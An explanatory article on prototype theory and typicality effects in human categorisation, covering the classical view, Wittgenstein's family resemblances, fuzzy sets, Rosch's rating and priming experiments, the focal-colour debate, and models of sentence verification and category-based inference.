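# Prototype theory and typicality effects in human categorisation

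## Categories, concepts and the idea that membership is all or nothing

Prototype theory is a psychological account of how people sort things into kinds. It proposes that people recognise something as a bird by comparing it with what birds are characteristically like, without going through a definition of "bird". The theory grew out of experiments by the American psychologist Eleanor Rosch in the 1970s, in which people readily rated some members of a category as better examples than others. They rated a robin, for instance, as a better example of a bird than a penguin. Psychologists use "typicality" to mean how good an example of its category something is. They use "typicality effects" to mean the differences in performance that go with typicality, such as classifying robins faster than penguins.

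Prototype theory arose in opposition to a much older idea about categories. On the older view, a thing either meets a category's definition or it doesn't, so membership never comes in degrees.

A category is a set of things that people treat as one kind, such as birds, games or odd numbers. A concept is the mental representation that a person uses to sort things into a category and to reason about them. The category name is only a word, such as "bird" in English or "oiseau" in French. One word can name two unrelated categories. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, gives the example of "bat", which names both an animal and a piece of baseball equipment. An item is the word, picture or thing that someone judges against a category. Experimenters often use words for whole kinds as items, so people may judge "robin" against the category bird, even though robins are themselves a category.

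Concept and category need separate words because people make mistakes. A child who thinks that bats are birds has a concept that sorts badly, but the category of birds does not gain a member. "Concept" is itself a slippery term. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, points out that researchers use it both for the representation that refers to birds and for the body of information about birds that a person stores along with it. Most of the argument over prototypes concerns the stored information. (Some philosophers deny that concepts are mental representations at all and identify them with abilities or with abstract meanings, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), the mental-representation view is the default in cognitive science.)

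### The classical view

On the classical view, which goes back to Aristotle, a concept is a definition. Smith and Medin (1981), in *The Classical View*, divide this view into three assumptions. First, a concept is a single summary of the whole category, so the concept of a bird has no separate entries for robins, chickens or a particular canary. Second, the features in that summary are singly necessary (every member has each of them) and jointly sufficient (anything with all of them is a member). Third, the definition of a category includes the defining features of any broader category that contains it. The definition of a square includes the features that define a quadrilateral (closed figure, four sides) and adds equal sides and equal angles, which is why every square is a quadrilateral.

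An item belongs to a category with defining features F1 to Fn if and only if it has all of those features. If each feature is either present or absent, the category has a sharp boundary. All members are also equal, since they pass the same test and the test does not allow for degrees of membership. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on categorisation, this means that no bird could be more of a bird than another.

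A necessary feature must be part of what makes something a member of a category, not just something all members share. Suppose, to take Smith and Medin's example, that no bachelor ever wore a wedding band. Every bachelor would then lack a wedding band, just as every bachelor is unmarried, but only being unmarried would be part of what makes someone a bachelor. Requiring features that are each necessary and together sufficient also excludes either-or concepts. A strike in baseball, for example, may be a pitch that the batter swings at and misses or one that the umpire calls, and no single list of such features covers both.

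Some categories fit the all-or-nothing view very well. An odd number is a whole number that leaves a remainder when divided by 2, and no whole number is partly odd. A grandmother is a female parent of a parent. A 38-year-old grandmother who runs marathons meets this definition as fully as an 80-year-old who knits, even if the second is closer to what people picture when they hear the word.

The classical view is also attractive as a theory because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes, it explains learning, categorisation and reference with a single structure. Learning a concept means assembling its defining parts, categorising an item means checking each part against it, and the concept refers to whatever the parts are true of. Linguists found definitions attractive for similar reasons. The textbook *Cognitive Linguistics*, in its chapter *Categorisation and idealised cognitive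 models*, reproduces the linguist Jerrold Katz's analysis of "chair" into ten features, including "portable", "seat for one" and "something with legs", which a beanbag chair lacks.

Psychologists also had reason to find definitions natural, since they built them into their experimental materials. For his 1920 monograph on concept learning, Clark Hull used unfamiliar visual forms made up of several features, so he could fix which features all instances of a concept shared. In 1956, Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin used categories such as "all red triangles", and experiments in this tradition measured how quickly a learner found the rule. Smith and Medin attribute much of this habit to convenience. Colour and shape are easy to vary on a card, whereas to study a feature like "can hold liquid" Hull would have had to give people real objects and let them discover the use. According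 to Smith and Medin, most of the significant work on artificial concepts between 1920 and 1970 took the classical assumptions for granted.

Experiments of this sort show that people can find and apply a definition when there is one, but because the experimenter supplied the definition each time, the results cannot show that "bird" has one. Bruner and colleagues, however, were mainly studying the strategies people use to work out which features matter, and they gave a whole chapter to concepts whose features are only probable.

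### Wittgenstein's doubt about "game"

The best-known objection to definitions comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein asks the reader to consider board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic Games, and to look for what they have in common instead of assuming that a shared name must mark a shared feature. Not all games involve competition between players, because patience has only one player. Not all involve winning and losing either, since a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it does neither. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but lacks most of the other features. Smith and Medin add that amusement is neither necessary nor sufficient for something to be a game, because professional footballers may not find their matches amusing, and whistling is an amusement that nobody counts as a game.

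Wittgenstein instead finds a network of overlapping similarities, which he calls family resemblances. Members of a family may share a build, an eye colour or a way of walking, without any one trait being common to them all. Similarly, a thread gets its strength from many overlapping fibres, none of which needs to run its whole length. In the same passage, reprinted with a commentary in Shawver's *Aphorism 65-69 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein considers defining a game as anything that has at least one of several groups of properties. He dismisses this as playing with words, like claiming that something does run through the whole thread, namely the overlapping of its fibres.

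Wittgenstein also argues that nobody has drawn a boundary around the concept of a game. Anyone may draw one for a special purpose, but the word was usable before that, just as people could measure a field in paces before someone defined a pace as 75 centimetres.

The lack of a common feature and the lack of a boundary are separate objections, and a category may be subject to only one of them. Strikes in baseball share no single list of defining features, but the rules settle what counts as one. "Tall" depends on a single feature, height, yet no line separates the tall from the rest.

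The argument from games is weaker than its reputation suggests, if Smith and Medin are right. They argue that saying a concept has no defining features amounts to saying that no one has found them yet, since one good proposal would refute either claim. Philosophers and psychologists may have searched among visible features when they should have tried abstract or functional ones. The argument is therefore empirical evidence of poor progress, not proof that defining features don't exist. But progress has been poor even where one would have hoped for better. Philosophers have spent decades trying to repair the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry records no agreed replacement.

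Smith and Medin found little support for the idea that biology can define birds and other living things, even if an everyday word like "game" is too loose to define. Linnaeus, the eighteenth-century founder of modern biological classification, had distinguished the features that make up the essence of a species from "properties", which all its members happen to share, and from "accidents", which only some have. Later taxonomists generally could not tell essence from properties, and some accidents turned out to matter for defining a species.

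Psychologists later turned Wittgenstein's family resemblance into a quantity, the degree to which an item shares attributes with other members of its category. The Open Encyclopedia's entry warns against attributing that theory to Wittgenstein. On its reading, his idea was that people impose a definition suited to their purpose when they use the word "game", and he never proposed that something is a game if it shares enough features with other games.

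### Fuzzy sets

Wittgenstein allowed categories to have no sharp boundary, and the engineer Lotfi Zadeh gave this idea a mathematical form. An ordinary set can be described by a function that assigns 1 to everything inside the set and 0 to everything outside. *Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965) lets the function take any value from 0 to 1. A fuzzy set A is a class with a membership function fA, where fA(x) is the grade of membership of x in A. Ordinary sets are the special case in which only 0 and 1 occur.

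Zadeh's example is the class of numbers much greater than 1. He gives 1 the grade 0, 5 the grade 0.01, 10 the grade 0.2, 100 the grade 0.95 and 500 the grade 1. He describes these grades as precise but subjective, and someone else could reasonably choose others. *Hedges* (Lakoff, 1973), a linguist's attempt to apply fuzzy sets to ordinary language, grades "tall" in the same way, suggesting 0 for an American man of 5'3", 0.3 at 5'7", 0.8 at 5'11" and 1 at 6'3".

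These grades measure degree of membership in a set that has no sharp criterion, though they are easy to mistake for probabilities. If the number 10 has a grade of 0.2 in the set of numbers much greater than 1, this does not mean there is a one-in-five chance that it belongs, since everything relevant about 10 is already known. Zadeh also supplied rules for combining fuzzy sets, so that the grade for "tall and rich" follows from the grades for "tall" and "rich". These rules later caused problems for psychologists who adopted them.

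The mathematics of fuzzy sets is sound whatever people's concepts are like, so it does not show that any everyday category is fuzzy. Hesitation about membership does not, by itself, show this either, because it can have other causes. Zadeh's own example is the class of animals, which clearly includes dogs and clearly excludes rocks but has an uncertain relation to starfish and bacteria. A zoologist would readily classify starfish as animals, so at least some of this uncertainty is ignorance. Smith and Medin defend the classical view in a similar way when they discuss whether a tomato is a fruit. People may hesitate because their concept of fruit is incomplete, or because they have two definitions, a botanical one based on seeds and a culinary one based on the part a food plays in meals. Some philosophers go further and hold that even "tall" has an exact boundary that nobody knows. Égré calls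 that position controversial, since it assumes a fact of the matter about whether a given person is tall, and thinks that vagueness in words is best explained by a mixture of open meaning and imperfect knowledge.

### Three questions about a robin, a penguin and a bat

Lakoff reported that Rosch had asked people to rank creatures by their "birdiness". Robins came first, then eagles, then chickens, ducks and geese, then penguins and pelicans, and finally bats. Cows had no place in the ranking. From this ranking, Lakoff concluded that being a bird is a matter of degree and that "A penguin is a bird" is therefore less true than "A robin is a bird". Some of the speakers he consulted saw no difference in truth between the two sentences. Lakoff guessed that they were assigning each creature entirely to the category it belonged to most.

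A simpler explanation is that those speakers were judging typicality, meaning how good an example of a bird each creature is, rather than membership, meaning whether it is a bird at all. By Lakoff's own description, the ranking measured how closely each creature matched the ideal of a bird. Lakoff thought that if membership were a yes-or-no matter, people would have refused to rank the birds or would have ranked them at random. But someone who is certain that penguins are birds can still rank them low without contradiction.

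*Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) uses T for typicality and M for degree of membership. Almost everyone agrees that robins and penguins are birds, so M is 1 for both, but T is higher for the robin. T can also vary among things that are clearly outside the category. People rank a bat above a cow for birdiness because it has wings and flies, though M is 0 for both. The ranking Lakoff reported places penguins next to bats but doesn't show that the category boundary lies between them.

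Even textbooks confuse how typical a member is with whether it is a member at all. *Categorisation and idealised cognitive models* cites penguins and ostriches as evidence that the category of birds has a fuzzy edge, arguing that they are less obviously birds than robins are because they cannot fly. Flightlessness makes a penguin an atypical bird, but few people doubt that it is a bird.

None of this rules out a common source for T and M. Hampton argues that both depend on a single underlying similarity, much as a teacher can use one set of marks to decide who passes and to rank those who do. T and M would still be different, just as the list of passes differs from the ranking.

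Even complete answers about typicality and membership would not settle what the mind stores. A person might rate the robin above the penguin, accept both as birds and reject the bat. They might store a prototype, a summary of what is most characteristic of birds, and find the robin closer to it. They might instead store only memories of particular birds, most of which resemble robins more than penguins. Or they might store a definition of "bird" along with some rough signs, such as small size and song, for recognising birds quickly. The typicality ratings would look the same in each case. Smith and Medin complained that psychologists of the 1970s often treated data on how people categorise as a direct view of what they store, when such data reflect both the stored information and the process that uses it. The ratings are therefore strictly compatible with the classical view, but according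 to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, a definition does not explain why people treat robins and penguins differently.

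## Typicality ratings in Rosch's studies of 1973 and 1975

Rosch studied colours and shapes before birds and furniture. English speakers largely agree on which shade is the truest red, and psychologists call such best examples focal colours. People may have coined the word "red" for a shade that already stood out to the human eye, or that shade may seem special only to those who have learned the word. Agreement among English speakers is consistent with both explanations, so Rosch tested people whose language lacked such colour words.

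### Colours and shapes among the Dani

The Dani live in the Indonesian part of New Guinea. At the time of Rosch's research, their language had two basic colour terms and no single words for geometric shapes. In work published in 1973, Rosch taught colour and shape categories to 162 Dani. She hypothesised that such categories form around "natural prototypes", examples that stand out perceptually to speakers of any language. Some participants learned categories with the presumed prototype at the centre, and others learned categories with it at the edge. If prototypes owed their special status to words, their position should not have affected how the Dani, who lacked those words, learned the categories.

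Roberson, Davidoff and Shapiro (2002) report in *Squaring the circle* that Rosch began the shape experiment by checking that the Dani did not already group figures into circles, squares and triangles. Seven people sorted 21 figures freely, and nine others chose the two most similar figures out of three. In both tasks, they put variants of the same shape together no more often than chance would predict.

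The learners then had to name 21 figures that fell into three groups of seven. In one version, the central members were a perfect circle, square and triangle, and the rest were distortions of them, for instance with a gap in the outline or a curve in place of a straight line. In the other six versions, the central members were distorted figures. For example, a set might consist of variations on a gapped circle, square and triangle, with the perfect shapes included only as the variants with the gap closed.

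The Dani learned a set more easily when the perfect shapes were central. They also learned the perfect shapes faster than the other figures, even in sets where those shapes were peripheral. Later, they tended to pick the perfect circles and squares as the best examples, but for triangles, any three-sided figure with straight sides served about equally well. The colour experiments followed the same logic and had similar results.

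If this is right, some prototypes come before the categories that people build around them, and before the words for those categories.

### The dispute over focal colours

Roberson, Davies and Davidoff (2000), in *Color categories are not universal*, tried to replicate Rosch's colour research with speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea with five basic colour terms. Rosch had reported that the Dani remembered focal colours better than other colours, even though they had no names for them. Guessing can produce such a result if people who are unsure tend to point to the most vivid chip, because they will then score well on vivid chips without remembering them any better. Once Roberson and colleagues corrected for this bias, Berinmo speakers showed no memory advantage for focal colours. They did not learn names for focal colours more easily either. Both English and Berinmo speakers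 were better at telling two colours apart when their own language had different words for them, but not when only the other language did.

The shape results did not replicate either. Roberson and colleagues gave Rosch's seven sets of figures to 28 adult Himba, herders in northern Namibia whose language also lacks words for circle, square and triangle. They found sets built around perfect shapes no easier to learn, and they learned the perfect triangle more slowly than any of the distorted ones.

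This is limited evidence against Rosch, because only three to five people learned each set and a modest advantage could easily have been missed. The Dani had also spent a good deal of time around Rosch's house, handling the test figures and other symmetrical objects such as buttons, whereas the Himba saw the figures only during the experiment. That difference could explain the conflicting results, but it would also mean that familiarity contributed to Rosch's original finding. The Himba also picked the perfect shapes as best examples more often than any other variant. Roberson and colleagues suspect a translation problem, with some people taking "best example" to mean the most unusual figure.

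Defenders of universal focal colours replied with much more data. Regier, Kay and Cook (2005), in *Universal Foci and Varying Boundaries in Linguistic Color Categories*, used a survey of 110 unwritten languages, averaging 24 speakers each. Each speaker named 330 colour chips and pointed to the best example of each colour term. These best examples clustered near those of English white, black, red, green, yellow and blue.

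Roberson and colleagues had suggested that a best example is the middle of the range of colours that a language groups under one word. If so, best examples should vary between languages as much as the middles do. Regier and colleagues measured how far each of the 110 languages lay from a comparison set of mostly written languages, and found that the best examples lay closer together than the middles. They also reconstructed most of the Berinmo colour boundaries from five best examples, using a model that assigned each chip to one of the five and allowed each category its own width. The model labelled 90% of the chips correctly, though they concede that such a fit is unsurprising with five adjustable widths.

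These findings concern which colours people choose as best examples. They do not re-establish the advantage in memory and learning that Rosch reported among people without the colour words, so each side could be right about its own evidence. Kay and Regier (2007) come close to this view in *Color naming universals*, arguing that the Berinmo data fit universal tendencies in how languages name colours, but that differences in naming go with differences in how speakers think about colour.

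*Focal colors across languages are representative members of color categories* (2016) offers a position between the two. It describes a statistical model that takes all the colours a word covers and calculates which of them best represents the whole. The model predicted best examples well across 112 languages, including the similarities and differences between them. It had already accounted for other kinds of human inference, so a best example of "red" may be special for the same general reason as a best example of "bird", without any wiring specific to red.

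More recent research has challenged the idea that the eye supplies ready-made colour categories. *Misconceptions about colour categories* lists, among four widespread errors in the field, the belief that the prototypes of English colour terms are perceptually salient. In *The origin of color categories*, Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024) trained four macaques, whose colour vision is nearly the same as ours, to match colours from memory. Over more than 200,000 trials, the animals showed no shared colour categories, although one seemed to have a category of its own. The role of language is also unsettled. In *Categorical color perception shown in a cross-lingual comparison of visual search*, Wakui (2025) points out that the earlier evidence from Himba speakers came from a short-term memory task, in which people may silently name a colour and then remember the name.

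### From colours to furniture

Even if the Dani results on colour had held up perfectly, they would have been weak evidence about categories such as furniture. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, Rosch (1975) pointed out that colour is a perceptual domain that probably has a physiological basis, and that many categories have no such basis. This left open whether people could also judge how good an example of furniture a lamp is, and whether they would agree.

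In 1973, Rosch asked people to rate six items from each of eight categories, some of them abstract, according to how well each item represented their idea or image of the category name. The ratings were reliable, and they predicted how quickly people could verify sentences of the form "A (member) is a (category)". But the test was an easy one because Rosch had picked the six items in advance to range from good to poor examples. She also had not chosen the categories systematically.

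Rosch dealt with both problems in Experiment 1 of the 1975 paper. She started from the concrete nouns that occurred at least ten times in a standard sample of about a million words of written English. A category qualified if at least five of its items were on that list and pictures could represent the items unambiguously. Only 17 qualified. Rosch then dropped seven because they were collections of parts (such as parts of the body), had an ambiguous name (people often use "animal" to mean "mammal"), or cut across too many other groupings (such as food). The remaining ten were fruit, bird, vehicle, vegetable, sport, tool, toy, furniture, weapon and clothing.

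The requirement that items be picturable was sensible, because later experiments in the series used pictures. But Rosch mentions "relative" and "number" as common categories that it excluded, and those are among the categories for which definitions work best. The results therefore cannot show whether all categories resemble "furniture".

Rosch took the items from William Battig and William Montague's 1969 lists of what people produced when given a category name. She included every item that at least ten people had produced and added rarer ones at random until each category had 50 to 60, leaving out jokes and obvious mishearings. Nearly every item was therefore something that at least one person had offered as a member.

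Students in three psychology classes filled in the forms as part of their class work. After Rosch removed incomplete forms and those of people who were not native speakers of English, 209 remained. Each page had a category name at the top and the items below it, and the students rated every item from 1 to 7. A 1 meant a very good example of their idea of the category, a 4 a moderate fit and a 7 a very poor fit. (Low numbers are good, which is easy to forget when reading studies that use the opposite direction.)

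In the instructions, Rosch first asked students to imagine a true red, then an orangish red and a purplish one, and told them that "some reds are redder than others". She said the same is true of other kinds of categories. For example, a retriever or German shepherd is a very "doggy" dog, and a Pekinese is less so. She told students not to confuse how good an example was with how much they liked it, since someone may prefer to own a Pekinese, and not to worry about why an item seemed a good or bad example.

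Rosch later took the students' willingness to do the task as evidence that categories have internal structure, meaning that some items represent a category better than others. This evidence is weakened because the instructions had already described categories this way. But the instructions did not indicate how to rate particular items, such as a lamp, so the students' agreement about those items is more informative than their willingness to rate them.

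*Prototypicality norms for 28 semantic categories* (Uyeda and Mandler, 1980), a replication, illustrates such ratings. Norms are published tables of average ratings that other researchers can reuse. In this study, 100 undergraduates in San Diego used the same scale with similar instructions, and 50 of them rated each category. The figures in brackets are standard deviations, which measure how widely individual ratings vary around the average.

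| Category | Good example | Middling example | Poor example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | chair 1.24 (0.59) | lamp 2.98 (1.63) | picture 5.32 (1.52) |
| Fruit | orange 1.14 (0.73) | watermelon 3.12 (1.59) | tomato 5.28 (1.80) |
| Vehicle | car 1.12 (0.85) | ship 3.84 (1.96) | skates 5.90 (1.52) |
| Bird | dove 2.04 (1.29) | hawk 3.20 (1.77) | vulture 4.74 (1.87) |
| Weapon | gun 1.40 (1.05) | cannon 3.36 (1.97) | automobile 6.18 (1.35) |

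### Agreement between averages and agreement between people

Rosch tested reliability by dividing the 209 students into two random halves and correlating their average ratings. The correlation was .97 or higher in every category. Average ratings from the 131 students who had lived mostly on the west coast of the United States and the 78 from the east coast correlated at .92 or higher. In the six categories that the 1973 study had also used, each category's six original items kept the same order when they appeared among dozens of others.

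These figures show that the averages are stable. It is tempting to conclude that the students agreed with one another, but that does not follow, because averaging removes individual differences. Suppose that the ratings of any two students correlate at r, and that each student departs from the common pattern in an independent way. A standard result in the theory of testing, the Spearman–Brown formula, then gives the correlation between the averages of two groups of n students:

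correlation between averages = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Each half of Rosch's sample had about 104 students. If the average correlation between two students' ratings were only .24, the Spearman–Brown formula would give a correlation between the two halves' mean ratings of 104 × .24 / (1 + 103 × .24), or .97. The halves could therefore agree almost perfectly even if one student's ratings were a poor guide to another's. Rosch's students may well have agreed much more than that, but we can't determine this from the split-half correlations.

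The standard deviations that Uyeda and Mandler published show the same pattern. Owl had an average rating of 3.40 and a standard deviation of 1.85, so many students must have differed by several points on a seven-point scale. Yet the average of 50 such ratings has a standard error of only about 0.26 (1.85 divided by the square root of 50), so a second group of 50 would probably produce nearly the same average.

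Raters agreed about the best examples. In nine of Rosch's ten categories, 95% of the students gave a 1 to the item with the best average. In the San Diego norms, ratings also vary little for chair, car and orange, and vary more for most items ranked lower. This agreement is partly due to the scale, since an average close to 1 leaves little room for disagreement.

### Two questions on one scale

In Rosch's instructions, a 7 means that the item fits the student's idea of the category very poorly "(or is not a member at all)". A student could therefore give a 7 to an item they considered a strange bird or to one they did not consider a bird. As a result, nobody can tell from a 7 alone whether the student was judging typicality or membership.

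Averaging makes this worse, as one entry in Uyeda and Mandler's norms shows. The list of countries included Africa because people had offered it when asked to name countries. Its average rating was 4.84, almost the same as the 4.74 for vulture in the bird category. Anyone who used only the averages would treat the two as equally poor examples of their categories, even though a vulture is undoubtedly a bird and Africa is not a country. Africa's standard deviation of 2.67 is the largest in the table and close to the maximum possible for that average, about 2.9. This can happen only if most students answered near one end of the scale or the other. Presumably some considered Africa a good example of a country and others did not consider it a country at all. Vulture's standard deviation of 1.87 suggests more answers in between.

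In a later experiment in the same paper, Rosch checked whether the results for poor examples arose only because people did not count them as members. Another remedy is to ask about membership and typicality separately. For *Natural categories* in 1978, Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg had 30 Princeton students judge membership and 24 others rate typicality.

The confusion matters for what Rosch concluded. The 1975 paper describes internal structure as covering views on which a category is not represented only by defining features with clear-cut boundaries, and on which some items represent it better than others. The ratings are direct evidence for the second part of that description only. The San Diego students also rated US states, giving California an average of 1.34 and Delaware 4.28. Both are states in full, by law, so Delaware's low rating, like the penguin's place in the ranking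 that Lakoff reported, does not mean partial membership. (That Californians chose California also suggests that familiarity, or plain local attachment, can get into the ratings despite an instruction to ignore liking.)

### How well later norms reproduce the ratings

According to Uyeda and Mandler, Rosch and Mervis (1975) found that people still rated items readily and reliably when they saw pictures instead of words. Uyeda and Mandler's own norms cover 28 categories, including all ten of Rosch's. Across those ten, the average ratings in the two sets correlated at .887 and the rank orders at .867. This is close agreement, given that Uyeda and Mandler tested a different group of students several years later and used shorter lists (30 items per category instead of 50 to 60).

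The correlation varied by category. It was .952 for weapons and .939 for clothing, but only .713 for birds, the category that textbooks use most. One likely reason is that the 30 birds were all fairly common answers, with no penguin or ostrich among them. Their average ratings ranged only from 2.04 to 4.74, compared with 1.40 to 6.18 for weapons. Random variation disturbs the order of items more when the true differences between them are small. In San Diego, robin ranked third, behind dove and bluejay, but was only 0.12 of a point from first place. A researcher can therefore rely on the norms to separate a robin from a vulture, but not to decide whether a robin is a more typical bird than a dove.

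Uyeda and Mandler also compared their ratings with how often people produce an item when given the category name. The rank correlation was moderate, averaging .546, and varied greatly between categories. The correlation with word frequency was much weaker, at .199, but they distrust that figure because a word count cannot separate orange the fruit from orange the colour. They advise experimenters studying typicality to hold production frequency constant, because otherwise a difference between good and poor examples might be due to how easily the items come to mind.

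More recent norms make such controls easier because they include many measures for the same items. One set covering 15 categories includes typicality ratings, separate ratings and rankings of goodness, familiarity, word frequency, the estimated age at which people learn each word, and the similarity of each pair of items.

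## How typicality affects speed, priming and inference

A typicality rating is an opinion given at an experimenter's request. If typicality also reflects how people think about categories, it should affect how they perform tasks where nobody mentions good or poor examples. Psychologists first tested this by measuring how long people take to decide whether an item belongs to a category.

### Verifying that a robin is a bird

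In a sentence verification task, people judge as quickly as possible whether a statement such as "A robin is a bird" or "A robin is a vehicle" is true or false. They rarely make mistakes, so the main measure is response time (Glass et al., 1977).

Rosch's 1973 ratings predicted how quickly adults answered in this task, with faster answers for better examples. She also tested children, and Glass et al. cite the study as evidence that the sentences adults take longer to judge are also the ones children learn to judge correctly at a later age. This could be because a penguin is harder to recognise as a bird at any age, or because people of any age hear less about penguins. The second explanation later became a serious objection.

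Lance Rips, Edward Shoben and Edward Smith confirmed and extended the result in the same year, using 12 items from each of three categories. They also used a measure that did not rely on asking people how good an example something was. According to Shoben, Rips and Smith (1978), in *Issues in Semantic Memory*, they applied multidimensional scaling to a set of animal names, a technique that turns judgments of similarity into a map on which similar animals lie close together. Features read off the map, such as size, predicted the typicality effects.

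People are faster to accept members of a category that are similar to it, but slower to reject non-members that are similar to it. In *Associative and Similarity-based Processes in Categorization Decisions*, Hampton (1997) timed 60 students as they sorted words into categories. They took 698 milliseconds on average to reject words from an unrelated category, but 798 milliseconds to reject words from a closely related one, such as footwear when the category was clothing.

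### Priming with a category name

Verification times show that typicality matters somewhere between reading the sentence and answering it, but not what comes to mind when someone hears the word "furniture", before any particular item appears. Rosch studied this in Experiments 2 to 9 of her 1975 paper.

Rosch used priming, which means giving people information shortly before they have to respond to something. The reasoning is that a prime can speed up a response only if it contains information that the response requires. In an earlier experiment, people saw a capital A two seconds before a pair of letters and had to say whether the pair matched. The prime helped even if the pair was "aa", so people must have prepared for something more abstract than the shape of a capital letter.

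In Experiment 2, people heard either a category name or an uninformative signal, and two seconds later saw two pictures or two words. They answered "same" if both items belonged to the same category. Some pairs were physically identical, such as the same chair twice. Others were different members of one category, such as a chair and a bed, and the rest came from different categories. Rosch chose good, middling and poor examples from her own norms.

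Hearing the category name first sped up responses to identical pairs of good examples and slowed down responses to identical pairs of poor ones, compared with hearing no name. When the items were two different members of one category, the name helped by about the same amount however good the examples were. It also helped when the items came from different categories.

People can see that two pictures of a chair match without knowing anything about furniture. If the word "furniture" still changes their response time, it has probably changed how quickly they take in the pictures. The slower responses to poor examples are hard to explain if the word brings to mind only a definition, because features that all furniture shares should have helped with all furniture. People apparently had in mind something closer to a chair than to the poor examples, and this interfered when a poor example appeared.

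Rosch designed Experiment 3 to test a simpler explanation, that people might not have considered the poor examples to be furniture at all and so were misled by the name. She concluded that the effect did not arise from poor examples that really belonged to another category. She conceded that the poor examples were still closer to other categories than the good ones were, but thought no better choice of items could have avoided this, because the best examples of real categories share the most with other members and the least with non-members.

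Experiment 4 tested whether the name prepared people for the pictures or affected their decision after the pictures appeared. Rosch presented the name and the pair simultaneously to 20 new participants, which should remove any effect that depends on preparation but leave any effect on the decision. For pairs of different items, some of the benefit remained, so it came at least partly from the decision. The contrast between good and poor identical pairs, however, depended on hearing the name in advance. In similar experiments with colours, Rosch had found that 200 milliseconds of warning was enough, less than half the time researchers usually allowed for forming a mental image.

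In Experiment 5, Rosch changed the instructions so that "same" meant physically identical, and the advance name stopped having any effect. With colours, it had worked under either instruction. The result suggests that people who hear "furniture" do not picture a chair. Rosch inferred that people who only have to compare appearances take in the objects at a different level, and a memory test in Experiment 6 supported this.

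*Cross-Category Differences in the Availability of Perceptual and Semantic Information* (Wagor, 1988) found that this conclusion holds only for some categories. Twenty students judged whether two pictures were identical. Half saw items from categories whose members look alike, such as insects, and the category name cut their average time from 670 to 643 milliseconds. The others saw items from visually varied categories, such as furniture, and the name made no difference (625 milliseconds with it, 623 without). The experiment did not test poor examples, but its results suggest that a category name does prepare people for a certain appearance if the category's members look alike.

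Rosch next asked whether people prepare differently for words and for pictures. In Experiment 7, participants did not know which they were about to see, and she found no sign that they prepared separately for each. The two seconds they had to prepare might have been long enough to hide a small difference, so she varied the interval in Experiment 8. She then found some evidence that people get ready for pictures sooner than for words. In the final experiment, she examined long practice with a small set of thoroughly memorised items.

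Nancy Evans questioned whether the priming effects required prototypes. In *Priming in semantic categories* (1979), Evans used individual items as primes and varied their similarity to the pair that followed. People answered "same" faster after a similar prime, even when the match in typicality between prime and pair was held constant. Rosch's finding may therefore be one case of a general rule that thinking of something makes it easier to respond to similar things. The finding would still stand, but it would be weaker evidence for a stored summary, because remembering a few ordinary chairs could prepare someone just as well.

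### Listing members and generalising from them

Typicality is also related to which items people name when they list the members of a category. Shoben and colleagues, like Uyeda and Mandler, found that typical items tend to have a higher production frequency, meaning that more people name them. The correlation was .63 across 72 pairs of an item and a category, such as turnip and vegetable.

The two measures can still differ. Hampton suggests that an item can be common without resembling the rest of its category, or similar to the rest but seldom encountered. Chickens are common but unlike most birds, while cuckoos are not very unusual birds but do not readily come to mind when people list birds. The items people list may therefore depend on how easily they retrieve each one as well as on how typical it is.

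Typicality also affects what people infer from a single member of a category. In 1975, Rips told participants about an island where one species had caught a disease, and asked them to estimate how many animals of the other species would have it too. People expected the disease to spread further when the first species was typical than when it was atypical. Collister and Tversky, in *Familiarity and Categorical Inference*, list this study among several showing that people rely on a category's internal structure when they make inferences about its members.

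In 1990, Daniel Osherson, Edward Smith and colleagues proposed a formula for such inferences. For an argument from one kind of animal to another, it can be written as

strength = α × similarity(premise, conclusion) + (1 − α) × coverage

The premise is the animal known to have the property, the conclusion is the animal to which the argument extends it, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. Coverage is the average similarity of the premise animal to the members of the smallest category that includes both animals. Suppose there are only four birds, and a robin's similarity is 1 to itself, 0.9 to a sparrow, 0.6 to a hawk and 0.3 to a penguin. The robin's coverage of birds is then 0.7. If the penguin's similarity to each of the others is 0.3, its coverage is 0.475. The similarity between robin and penguin is the same in both directions, so the robin's higher coverage makes "robins have it, so penguins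 do" a stronger argument than the reverse. If the conclusion is about all birds, only coverage matters, and the robin is again the stronger premise.

Coverage measures how central an item is to its category. Central items are usually good examples, but not always. The best example of a diet food, for instance, may be one with no calories, which is an extreme rather than an average. *Reevaluating the determinants of category-based induction* reports experiments with natural and artificial categories whose best examples are ideals. People still drew the strongest inferences from the average members. Inferences therefore seem to depend on an item's similarity to the rest of the category, and typicality ratings predict inference strength to the extent that they track that similarity.

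### Three explanations of the verification times

In her 1975 experiments, Rosch studied what people represent about categories rather than the steps by which they use that knowledge, and she wrote in 1978 that her principles of categorisation were not meant as a model of processing. Other researchers proposed models of how people verify sentences such as "a robin is a bird", but they disagreed about whether people work out the answer or retrieve it from memory.

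In the feature comparison model, which Smith, Shoben and Rips published in 1974, each word has some features that define the concept and others that are only characteristic of it. The defining features of "bird" include being animate and having feathers, and the characteristic ones include being a certain size. In the first of two stages, a person compares all the features of two words, defining or not, to judge their overall similarity. If the similarity is very high, as for robin and bird, the person answers "true" at once. If it is very low, as for pencil and bird, the person answers "false". If it is in between, as when penguin or bat is compared with bird, the person goes on to a second stage and checks only the defining features.

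Typicality then affects how often people need the second stage. If the first stage takes time t1, the second takes t2, and a proportion p of trials reach the second, the average time is

t1 + p × t2

In the original fit of the model to data, the second stage took an estimated 280 milliseconds (t2) for categories such as bird and fruit. If 10% of robin trials and 50% of penguin trials needed the second stage (invented figures), responses to robin would be faster on average by 0.4 × 280, or 112 milliseconds.

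The model is a precise version of the idea that people may store a definition of "bird" along with some rough signs for recognising birds quickly.

The estimates also support a less obvious prediction of the model, that checking defining features should take less time for a broad category such as animal than for bird, because animal should have fewer of them. The estimate was 161 milliseconds for animals and plants, compared with 280 for the narrower categories. A second way of fitting the model gave a smaller difference, 245 against 311, and in an earlier experiment the same researchers had found no reliable effect of category size once they corrected for relatedness.

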